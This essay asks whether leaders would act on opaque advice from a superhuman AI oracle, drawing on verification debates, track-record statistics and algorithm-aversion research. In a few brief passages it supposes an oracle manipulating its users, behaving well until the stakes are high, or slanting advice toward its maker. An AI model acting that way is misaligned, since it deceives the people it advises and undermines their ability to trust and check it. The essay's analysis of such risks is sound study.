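# Would leaders act on superhuman AI advice they cannot understand or verify?

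## The question and the argument, premise by premise

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and gives advice but takes no action in the world itself. Most of the literature on oracles is about how to keep such a system from doing harm when it is far more intelligent than the people who consult it. How much it would help those people is a separate question. An oracle can contribute only through people, who decide whether to act on its answers.

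Suppose a country has quarrelled for ten years with a stronger neighbour over a stretch of sea, and talks open in a month. Its government has an AI oracle with a better record than any human adviser. The oracle recommends giving up the fishing rights before the talks and asking for nothing in return. The foreign minister, the ambassador, the chief of the defence staff and two retired negotiators all call this a blunder. When the prime minister asks for reasons, the oracle produces four pages about factions in the neighbour's ruling party. Nobody in the room can confirm these claims, which rest on thousands of smaller estimates, too many for anyone to read before the talks.

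If the oracle is right, conceding would leave the country better off than any route the advisers proposed. If the prime minister refuses, the country ends up where it would have been without the oracle, and probably nobody ever finds out what the concession would have brought.

The oracle in this story gives superhuman advice, meaning recommendations that lead on average to better results than those of the best human experts. Some of the recommendations will still be bad, and they won't be marked as such. The advice is also opaque, meaning that the person receiving it cannot follow the reasons for it. Opaque advice is not necessarily unverifiable. Verifying advice means establishing that it is good before acting on it, whether or not one understands why. For example, a computer can check a proof that no living mathematician can follow. Conversely, a minister may follow every step of an argument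 about a foreign cabinet and have no way to find out whether its factual claims are true.

The edge is how much better the results would be if the decision-maker followed the advice in full instead of relying on their own judgment. The realised edge is the gain that the oracle's owners actually get. When the prime minister refuses the advice, the realised edge is zero.

### Where the idea comes from

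An "Oracle AI" is an AI confined to answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the proposal in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and they feared what a superintelligent system with flawed goals might do with its power. This restriction looked like a way to limit the danger, but they found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. For instance, the oracle might manipulate the people it talks to, and somebody has to decide which questions are safe to ask.

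Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI systems into "castes". Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately achieve. For example, one can ask an oracle for the plan that a genie would have carried out.

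That equivalence assumes an operator who does what the plan requires. An oracle with a hesitant operator is weaker than a genie, and the argument below is meant to settle how much weaker.

The question matters because some people expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, one commenter gives Bostrom's standard as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination" and wonders whether the United States came near it with its first atomic bombs. Another replies that a government facing equal chances of hegemony and destruction would probably have declined the gamble. The exchange is speculative history, but it illustrates that a lead is decisive only if its holder will use it, a condition the definition leaves implicit.

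Scenario writers tend to pass over this step. In one ending of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of near-term AI development, a superintelligence gives a committee of company leaders and government officials "extremely good advice" that furthers their goals, and the committee then uses its power. In the summary of that ending, the main obstacle is a rival Chinese AI, and there is no discussion of whether a dozen executives and officials would believe the advice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already criticised a broader assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, in a review of Bostrom's book that the reading guide cites in *Superintelligence 8*. Distrust of advice would be one concrete reason why greater intelligence might not bring correspondingly greater power.

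### The argument

1. Much of the edge lies in recommendations that humans would not have reached.
2. Many of these recommendations cannot be verified before acting.
3. Decision-makers discount what they can neither understand nor verify.
4. Advice that people follow late, seldom or in part loses much of its value.

Therefore the realised edge is much smaller than the potential one.

**Premise 1.** The oracle's advantage seems to lie in its surprising recommendations, because it adds little beyond reassurance when it recommends what the cabinet would have done anyway. The objection is that ordinary good advice may already be very valuable if it arrives faster and reaches everyone who needs it.

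In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman in effect made a long case for this objection by imagining trusted AI advisers at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hardly anything they recommend is strange. Governments should have spent far more on detecting outbreaks. The CDC, the American public health agency, should not have blocked other laboratories' tests while its own was failing. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine production in advance, should have had something like ten times the money or more. Shulman estimates that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He also says that the people who best understood the situation already tended to believe that vaccines could come much faster than before.

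If that case is typical, premise 1 is too strong, because much of the AI's advantage would lie in identifying which human experts are right. But the example also counts against optimism, because much of this advice was available from people at the time, with reasons any minister could follow, and governments still acted on too little of it.

**Premise 2.** The prime minister's oracle predicts how a foreign party will react to a concession, and the only real test of that prediction is to concede. Much high-level strategy is like this, because the event happens once and no one sees how the alternative would have turned out. The first two premises also reinforce each other. Leaders usually check an adviser's recommendation by asking other advisers, but the further it is from anything humans would have thought of, the less informative their agreement or disagreement is.

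Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* is hopeful about AI advice. It imagines every government in the world listening to AI advisers and finding stable agreements with its rivals as a result. The essay assumes that the advisers produce good answers, but its reasons for scepticism include that it might be too hard to validate them. The main objection to premise 2 is that some answers, above all mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to find, and an owner could have the oracle work mostly on such questions.

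**Premise 3.** The argument has a small gap here. Premise 2 supplies advice that nobody can verify, while premise 3 concerns advice that people can neither verify nor understand. Perhaps the oracle could simply explain its advice. Grace, discussing genies that describe their plans before carrying them out, gives a reason for doubting that this would help much. The future is large and complicated compared with a human brain or a short conversation, so the machine would have to summarise a great deal, and the listener would depend on it to point out whatever mattered. Likewise, the four pages on the prime minister's desk are an explanation of a sort, but they wouldn't allow a sceptic to find the mistake, if there is one.

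Two opinions from internet forums differ on whether leaders would then discount the advice. One writer, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis and is enthusiastic about AI systems that do strategic thinking, still expects much of their high-level advice to be somewhat ignored, as prediction markets and economists are now. In this writer's view, the world already has better forecasts than it uses, and improving them further would not change much quickly.

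The other opinion comes from the co-founder of a startup that had raised more than $75 million. This person argued that investors and senior managers are terrified of additional risk because they answer for failures. The co-founder expected them never to put an AI in charge of corporate strategy, but to let AI assistance spread through their firms as long as it only gave recommendations. This prediction that companies will choose oracles over sovereigns is plausible, but it doesn't show that they would follow the oracles' advice. A board can welcome recommendations in general and still reject each one that alarms it, because its members would still fear being blamed if they followed an AI's recommendation to, say, close the most profitable division.

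A reply in the same exchange pointed to automated trading, where firms let software commit enormous sums. One of them, Knight Capital, lost $440 million in under an hour through a software fault. Another participant answered that the sophisticated part of most trading systems is itself an oracle, because it predicts prices, and turning those predictions into trades is straightforward, within limits set by separate risk controls. This answer seems the better guide to when premise 3 fails. Traders do not debate each prediction because they decided in advance to act on all of them within limits, and they could do so because they can check the predictions against the market every day. A prime minister has far fewer chances to test advice this way, with perhaps a handful of comparable negotiations in a career.

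There are two serious objections to premise 3. The first is that people often rely on machines too much, in which case the worry would be that leaders trust AI advice too readily. The second is Shulman's argument that leaders would have strong incentives to listen. The leaders of a country like the United States or China want results, and they could have AI systems that their own allies had built or at least audited. They could also cite the advice to defend controversial decisions. Once everyone knows what the trusted AI recommends, a politician who goes against it and fails looks much worse than one who followed it.

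This is a good point about a public adviser on a public question. It works less well for the prime minister, who cannot publish an analysis of the neighbour's internal feuds a month before talks with the neighbour. Shulman does not treat trust as automatic, and in the same interview asks how people could know that they can rely on AI advice when the stakes are high. Shulman's example is someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and ChatGPT answers that the best rules are ones that favour OpenAI.

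**Premise 4.** Delay does harm even when the leader eventually says yes. A concession that would win goodwill before talks begin may win none in their third week. A plan may also achieve little once its boldest step is removed. Grace notes that checking in with an AI once a day might slow it only a little if it did its other work unattended, but that requiring a human to understand every decision fully could make it very slow, perhaps too slow to compete with AI systems that run with less oversight. An oracle does nothing unattended, so its normal use is closer to the slow case.

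However, following a few well-chosen recommendations may be enough. If most of the advantage comes from three or four decisions, an owner who ignores the AI's other advice loses little. One commenter in Grace's group similarly argues that a project would not need to control half the world's economy to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a small, carefully chosen part might be enough.

### How strong the premises need to be

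Each premise contains a "much" or a "many", and the conclusion is sensitive to what those words mean. Some invented numbers make this clear. Let *a* be the share of the edge that lies in recommendations humans would not have reached, *b* the share of that part which nobody can verify, and *c* the share of the unverifiable part which the decision-maker turns down. If people follow all the other advice promptly, the fraction of the edge lost is

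*a* × *b* × *c*.

If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, someone could fairly call all of the first three premises true. The loss is then 0.21, so the owners keep 79% of the edge. That loss matters, but it would be strange to call the remaining edge "much smaller". If all three values are 0.9, the loss is about 0.73 and the owners keep 27%.

So moderate versions of the first three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Either those premises must hold in a strong form, or premise 4 must provide much of the support, because leaders accepted recommendations too late or accepted ones that depended on others they refused. For the same reason, evidence that people sometimes reject good advice from machines is not enough. The conclusion depends on how often they reject it and how much of the value was in the part they rejected.

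### Unwilling or unable

A government can trust an oracle completely and still fail to benefit from its advice. Suppose the prime minister believes the oracle and orders the concession it recommends, but the fisheries ministry takes seven weeks to draft the legal instrument. By then the advantage is gone, even though no one discounted the advice.

Shulman's account of the pandemic separates the two failures well. Donald Trump, then president, wanted a vaccine before the election and so needed little persuading. But Shulman says that even a president that keen would have lacked the technical understanding and could not have hired enough trusted experts to push the work through wherever it stalled. He expects AI to remove this shortage by supplying as much skilled labour as any goal requires. That is only partly true of an oracle in the strict sense. It can find the regulation causing the delay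 and draft a replacement, but a person still has to sign the replacement, and other people have to stop applying the old regulation.

The two failures are hard to tell apart in practice, because a leader's inability to act often comes from the unwillingness of officials further down. The officials in the fisheries ministry may be slow because the job is difficult, or because they have heard where the idea came from and think it is mad. Even if the oracle convinces the prime minister, the order then has to pass through a few hundred other people who have not seen even the four pages.

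## Checking advice without understanding it

Premise 2 concerns verification, and understanding is a separate matter. The two combine in four ways.

| Follows the reasons | Can check the advice | Example | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An engineer recommends a thicker beam and hands over the load calculation | Reasons and a test |
| No | Yes | Software produces a railway timetable by a method nobody can follow, and a clerk confirms that no two trains need the same platform at once | A test |
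| Yes | No | A diplomat argues that a foreign government is bluffing because it faces an election | How plausible the argument sounds |
| No | No | The prime minister's oracle recommends giving up the fishing rights | Trust in the adviser |

Leaders are used to advice like the diplomat's, and understanding the argument may feel to them like checking it. Accepting the timetable probably feels less comfortable, although the clerk has much better grounds for doing so.

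Mathematicians were checking proofs they did not understand long before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls that in 1985, as a new graduate student in computer science, he spent many hours on the manuscript of a difficult proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind them, and he had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague worked out a different proof. With some other famous theorems, he gave up and trusted the authors and whoever else he hoped had read the paper.

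### Two results from 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether any assignment of values to *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least 2 to the power *cn* steps. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted it. The new algorithm's exponent grows roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* increases, so it eventually drops below *cn* whatever the value of *c*.

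OpenAI published the argument together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was "toast". By 1 November the same blog had published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which assumed that the new proofs were correct.

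Henry Yuen proved part of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and had hoped ever since to return to the rest, but OpenAI's AI proved it first. Like other experts, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he gave as his reason that there was supposedly a Lean version, and added that digesting the proof would take some time.

The computer proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a certain statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one, which is a far smaller job than following the proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result without judging the proof, and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Scientific American, reporting on another of OpenAI's proofs, says that Lean certification "all but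 guarantees" correctness.

This case shows only a limited amount about leaders, partly because Lean was not the only reason for confidence. Anthropic had released its own refutation, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs, so by the time Fortnow wrote, some people understood why the hypothesis was false. He had been more guarded three weeks earlier, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), he wrote "if they hold up", although two of the three results he picked out also had Lean versions.

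The other is that believing the result carried almost no risk. A complexity theorist who wrongly accepted the proof would have had to correct a blog post. Szeider calculated that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that any computer could store.

More was at stake with HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way to show that a message comes from its apparent sender. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the work was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and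 mostly gave the model advice on managing the project.

Checking the attack didn't take much expertise either. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* likens the secret key to a tidy description of a grid, and the public key to a scrambled description of the same grid. Anyone who can recover a tidy description from the scrambled one can sign messages as though they owned the key. A checker can therefore test the attack by starting from a public key, recovering a working secret key, signing something with it and seeing whether the official software accepts the signature. Anthropic's code does this, and The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, gives its expected running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on one large server.

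Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers, who had already had weeks to study it, withdrew the scheme the next day. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells assessments of cryptographic systems, reports that Anthropic sent the designers the attack in June and that they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement.

The demonstration did not settle everything, because it broke only HAWK-256, a small version that existed as a target for attackers. For the sizes intended for real use, the case rests on a mathematical argument. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that recovering a key comes down to solving a standard problem in about half as many dimensions. The estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out in practice.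 The designers abandoned HAWK because restoring the old margin of safety would have made it uncompetitive. Still, they did so within weeks of hearing from a company that its AI had found a flaw in a scheme that had been open to attack since 2022.

Anthropic also announced that Mythos had sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody could test the attack by running it in full, because that would require about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under a single key. Anthropic instead measured the parts separately and ran the whole method only on a toy cipher. Mythos found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and specialists would presumably have been quicker. But Anthropic says that Mythos's attack on HAWK was much easier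 to verify because it runs from end to end.

Testing the parts can also mislead. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted a different attack on HAWK. Independent experiments supported three of its assumptions, but the researchers had to concede that they had miscounted a set of mathematical objects and that the main algorithm therefore appeared to be far slower than they had thought.

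People sometimes act on results they can neither understand nor check. Around the start of December 2026, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to hurry their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, citing discoveries by unnamed AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). The companies withheld their methods and did not say which algorithms were affected, according to BagheeraAltered's security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). The industry still sped up its move, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, brought its target for completing the change forward from 2029 to 2027.

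This counts against a strong form of premise 3, but probably only slightly. The firms were told to do sooner what they already planned to do, and if the warning is exaggerated, they will have spent some money early. They also had assurances from an intelligence agency and two rival laboratories, and some may have seen more evidence in private. By contrast, the prime minister's oracle recommends a concession that every adviser in the room opposes and that would be hard to take back.

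### Why a negotiation has no such test

Anyone with Anthropic's code can test the HAWK attack on as many new keys as they like, and a failed attempt harms nobody. But the prime minister can't test the concession without making it, and can make it only once.

The standard for passing is also unclear. Official software defines a valid signature, and Szeider could compare a formal statement with the question that computer scientists had asked. Nobody can write down a comparable statement of what a country wants from its neighbour. If the concession led to a treaty that held for six years and then collapsed, some historians would call it a success and others a humiliation.

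Another difficulty is that a foreign government, unlike a cryptographic key under attack, reacts to what the other side does. It may find out that an oracle recommended the concession, work out why, and hold out for another.

Parts of a plan may be easy for staff officers to check, such as whether there is enough fuel, whether a bridge will carry a tank and when the tide turns. These checks can expose a bad plan, but they cannot show that a plan is good if its success depends on how the enemy responds. War games are of limited help here because they test a plan against their designers' assumptions. If the AI's advantage is that it understands the enemy better than the designers do, its best recommendation may fail in the game.

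### Is checking easier than finding?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much valuable advice resembles the HAWK attack in this respect. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took the most pessimistic position. He argued that humans could not check any output of a very powerful AI that would be enough to make the world safe. Such a system considers options that people would not think of, and the real world is too complicated for anyone to trace the results of its outputs in advance. In his view, if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be weaker than humans in that area.

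Paul Christiano, who has researched how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He appealed to experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also rejected the idea that safety must come from a single decisive act. An AI could make many smaller contributions, for instance to alignment research, and people could evaluate them as they arrived.

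John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022) that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. Much of the appeal of the idea that checking is easier comes from computer science, especially a class of problems called NP. For example, filling in a sudoku may take an hour, while checking the answer takes a minute. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples don't show that checking is easier than finding for other problems.

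Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Some quantum computing experiments show a similar gap. They produce samples from a complicated probability distribution, and Aaronson notes in *Updates!* that directly checking these samples on an ordinary computer takes exponential time.

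A buyer can choose to accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Lean does roughly this for mathematics. But the buyer must then also reject every good program for which no such proof is available. An oracle's owners who accepted only advice that came with a proof would likewise lose part of their advantage, possibly a large part if the most valuable advice is about how rivals will behave.

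Christiano's appeal to experience has a different weakness, which is that the people who check a result in ordinary research are about as capable as those who found it, while an oracle's owners are much less capable than the oracle. Suppose that checking a result takes any given thinker a hundredth of the effort of finding it. If the oracle has done the equivalent of a century of human thought about the neighbour, a person would still need a year to check the result, and the talks open in a month. The AES attack already looks a little like this. Anthropic expects researchers to become a bottleneck in validating what models produce. According to Qtonic Quantum, participants in the public discussion of HAWK were soon asking for machine-checkable proofs or small working demonstrations, since nobody could examine every claim.

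Other AI systems could do much of the checking, as Christiano and others have proposed. The leader would then have to decide which AI to believe. A game called Deception Chess simulates this problem by giving a weak player several advisers, some of whom lie.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on research and engineering, where advice can usually be checked with an experiment or a proof. But his evidence comes from those fields, so it has little bearing on advice to the prime minister about when to concede or attack.

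### Track records

When people cannot check a piece of advice, they can still look at how often its source has been right. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post that criticises too much emphasis on provably good learning algorithms, asks whether people board aeroplanes because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. A good enough record would let a leader follow an oracle without understanding or checking its advice, but the length of the record required is a difficulty.

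Suppose that the oracle's recommendations each fail with the same probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance of seeing *n* successes and no failures is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 20%, a run of 30 successes would happen about once in 800 tries, so anyone who sees such a run can be fairly sure that the failure rate is lower than that. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give the observed record a probability below 5%. The largest value that survives satisfies

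(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 successes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. A single failure changes the 3 to about 4.7, so the oracle would need more than 470 cases to show the same. The approximation is inaccurate for very short records, but the exact equation still works. By that equation, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

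Requiring a failure rate of 1% may be unfair, because superhuman advice only has to be better than the alternative, and human advisers on war and peace fail often. If they fail 40% of the time, six successes in a row are enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that the oracle does better. However, an oracle that fails 20% of the time, half as often as the humans, would have only about a one in four chance of getting all six decisions right. A good chance of telling those two failure rates apart would require about 35 comparable decisions.

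No prime minister makes 35 comparable decisions about war or peace. The few they face differ in the opponent, the weapons and the stakes, so the oracle's advice probably doesn't have a single failure rate across them. The results take years to appear and remain in dispute afterwards. By then the developer will have replaced the oracle with a newer model, and it is unclear how much weight leaders should give the old model's record when judging the new one.

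An oracle can partly get round this by making thousands of small predictions, whether or not anyone follows its advice. It could forecast how the neighbour's parliament will vote next week, which officials will lose their posts and what the foreign ministry will announce. Within a few months its owners would have a long record of its accuracy on the country that worries them. This would be real evidence, and a prime minister would be foolish to ignore it. But the record would mainly cover the neighbour's ordinary behaviour. The recommendation depends on how the neighbour would respond to an unprecedented concession, and forecasting votes might not test the oracle's ability to predict that.

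An oracle's success on small decisions may also fail to carry over to large ones, because the two differ in kind. Three hundred good recommendations about buying office equipment put a limit on the oracle's failure rate for such purchases, but not for wars. In a war, the oracle has fewer past cases to learn from and an enemy trying hard to deceive it. An oracle with aims of its own might also behave well until the stakes are high.

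Even if the failure rate stayed the same, a failure would cost more on a bigger decision. Suppose 300 recommendations each saved a government $1 million, and the oracle then proposes something that would cost $100 billion if it went wrong. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected cost is $1 billion, more than three times the $300 million saved so far. The proposal may still be worth accepting if the gain is large enough, but the savings on office equipment are very little evidence of whether it is.

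### Never finding out

A leader's own decisions can also stop the machine's track record from growing. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker who supervises a machine through a long series of cases and chooses in each whether to act. In the paper's example, a physician decides whether to take a biopsy, and finds out whether the machine was right only after taking one. The physician is rational and updates correctly on new evidence but, because the stakes are high, focuses on making the best choice for the current patient.

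De Véricourt and Gurkan found conditions under which such a decision-maker never learns whether the machine is better. The decision-maker never ignores the machine altogether, but keeps overruling it from time to time, indefinitely.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how learning can stall. Suppose the prime minister thinks it equally likely that the oracle's boldest recommendations are right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. The country gains 1 unit if a recommendation succeeds, loses 3 if it fails, and stays as it is if the prime minister refuses. The overall chance of success is 70%, so accepting has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the prime minister refuses. Refusing gives the prime minister no new evidence about the oracle's quality, so the odds are the same for the next bold recommendation, and the prime minister refuses again. If the oracle is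 right 90% of the time, the country misses an average gain of 0.6 units with each refusal.

A single success would have changed this by raising the probability that the oracle is the good kind from 50% to 64%, which would have made the next recommendation just worth accepting. So it can be worth accepting a small expected loss the first time to learn something about the oracle. With these numbers, following the oracle's advice until its first failure is worthwhile if at least four such decisions lie ahead. With three or fewer, it is better to refuse every time. Four is close to the number of comparable negotiations in a political career, and much of the benefit from a longer record would go to the prime minister's successors.

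The model assumes that people can observe less than they often can in real life. A tumour that a physician misses usually becomes apparent later, and a government that refuses to concede at least learns how the talks went without the concession. These observations help, but which ones are available depends on the kind of advice. A government learns how an attack would turn out only by attacking, which means following advice to attack or disobeying advice against it. An oracle that advises restraint and is obeyed might therefore keep a country out of several disastrous wars without any record of having done so.

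In a later version of *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), Grand-Clément and Pauphilet present de Véricourt and Gurkan's model as an alternative to algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than what they choose instead. Someone who only counted overrides would have trouble telling the two apart, because a leader who is prejudiced against machines and a leader who has reasoned correctly from too little evidence can both reject the same good advice year after year.

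## How people weigh advice, and when they reject algorithms

Researchers in a laboratory, unlike leaders in a cabinet room, know how good the advice is, so they can measure how much people lose by not using it well. Psychologists usually do this with the judge-advisor experiment, which has three steps.

1. A participant, the judge, answers a question with a number, such as the distance between two cities.
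2. The judge sees an advisor's answer to the same question.
3. The judge gives a final answer, often with a small payment for accuracy.

The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the two answers that the judge then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a judge first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130. The judge has given the advice a weight of 30/100 = 0.3. If the advice was exactly right, the judge's error has shrunk from 100 to 70.

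The judge usually sees only a number, with no reasons and no way to check it before answering. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of premise 3, though on a very small scale.

### How much weight is right

The best weight depends on how good the advisor is. Suppose the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent, and neither person tends to guess too high or too low. Let *s*² be the average squared error of the judge's first estimates and *a*² that of the advisor's. A judge who gives the advice a weight of *w* ends up with an average squared error of

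(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*a*²,

which is smallest when

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which means averaging their estimates. If the advisor's typical error is a third of the judge's, the best weight is 0.9.

People usually give less than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be a little lower, since there were signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. Researchers also normally record a weight of zero when a judge moves away from the advice, which pushes the average up.

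Bailey and colleagues found that the weight judges gave to advice did not depend on the judges' age, their gender or how individualistic their culture was. When the researchers analysed several possible influences together, only signs of the advisor's quality had an independent effect. Judges gave a weight of 0.32 to advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 to those with a neutral description and 0.48 to those who sounded good. The combined analysis left out the actual accuracy of the advice because the researchers could establish it for only 35% of the results.

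A weight of 0.48, meaning that the judge moves 48% of the way toward the advice, is about right for an advisor who is the judge's equal and too low for one who is much better. If the advisor's typical error is a third of the judge's, this weight still achieves 79% of the reduction in squared error that adopting the advice outright would bring. Leaders could therefore get most of the benefit of a superhuman AI's advice without fully adopting it if strategy consisted of estimating quantities, but strategy involves more than that.

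However, the prime minister cannot average conceding with not conceding. Take the payoffs used earlier, where a successful concession gains the country 1 unit and a failed one costs it 3. Conceding is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. Suppose the prime minister starts out at 20% and the oracle says 95%. With a weight of 0.48, the prime minister's new estimate is

0.20 + 0.48 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.56.

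The prime minister is fairly open-minded, giving the oracle's advice a weight of 0.48, but still refuses it. Ignoring the oracle would have led to the same decision, and only a weight above 0.73 would have changed it. A prime minister who started at 60% and gave the advice the same weight would have reached 77% and accepted. Ordinary discounting may therefore do little harm when the advice is close to what the leader already thought, but remove the entire benefit when it is not. This is an extrapolation, since Bailey and colleagues studied only numerical estimates, not choices between courses of action.

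However, they found that judges who knew nothing special about the advisor gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer but 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as share price forecasts. Foreign policy is uncertain too, so leaders might be more willing to shift toward advice there than the overall average suggests.

### Advice from far away

The calculation for the prime minister assumed that the weight stays the same however surprising the advice is, but this may be wrong. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv reported in 2004 that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate. If leaders do the same, the oracle's most surprising advice would influence them least, even though, according to premise 1, most of the oracle's value lies in such advice.

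This kind of discounting can be sensible. Someone who believes that Paris is about 1,000 kilometres from Rome should ignore a stranger who says 9,000. The formula for the best weight does not include how far the advice is from the judge's own estimate, but it assumes that the judge knows how good the advisor is. A judge who doesn't know can treat an implausible answer as evidence that the advisor is unreliable. When an oracle has a far better record than its owners, a large disagreement should more often make the owners doubt their own judgment. People probably don't make this switch easily, because their own view still looks right to them.

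The evidence for the effect of distance is also mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found no sign of it when 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. The paper tested for a correlation between people's first guesses and how much weight they gave the advice. This is a weak test, because it could miss the effect if some people started too high and others too low.

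### Deserting an algorithm after it errs

Most advisors in this research were people, or the judges thought they were. Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that people treat advice from algorithms less favorably than advice from other people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this tendency its name. In this literature, an algorithm can be any fixed formula or rule for making forecasts, often much simpler than anything now called AI.

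In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done on the course, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. First, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw how accurate the model had been for 15 students. A third group did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten forecasts would depend entirely on their own answers or entirely on the model's.

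In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Two of these studies asked people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's on that task and 15–29% larger on the task about students. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and a person's results saw the model do better, and this group was still less likely to choose it than people who had seen nothing of its performance.

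Human mistakes did not have this effect. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no experience of either forecaster and 2.49 among those who had watched the model forecast. People's confidence in themselves fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after they watched their own forecasts fail, a difference that could easily be chance.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason people reject algorithms. In the largest study, people who had not seen how the model or the human forecasters performed expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They were also far too optimistic about the human forecasters, though less so.

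This complicates the idea that a track record would let leaders rely on an oracle they cannot check, because a record long enough to be informative would include failures. Telling an oracle that fails 20% of the time from advisers who fail 40% of the time would take 35 decisions, and the oracle would be wrong in about seven of them. After watching those decisions, the prime minister might be less willing to follow it than before. Each failure would look worse if the oracle's makers had advertised it as superhuman.

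However, "desert" is a strong word for what most participants did. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, seeing it perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%, which was still a majority.

### Preferring the algorithm

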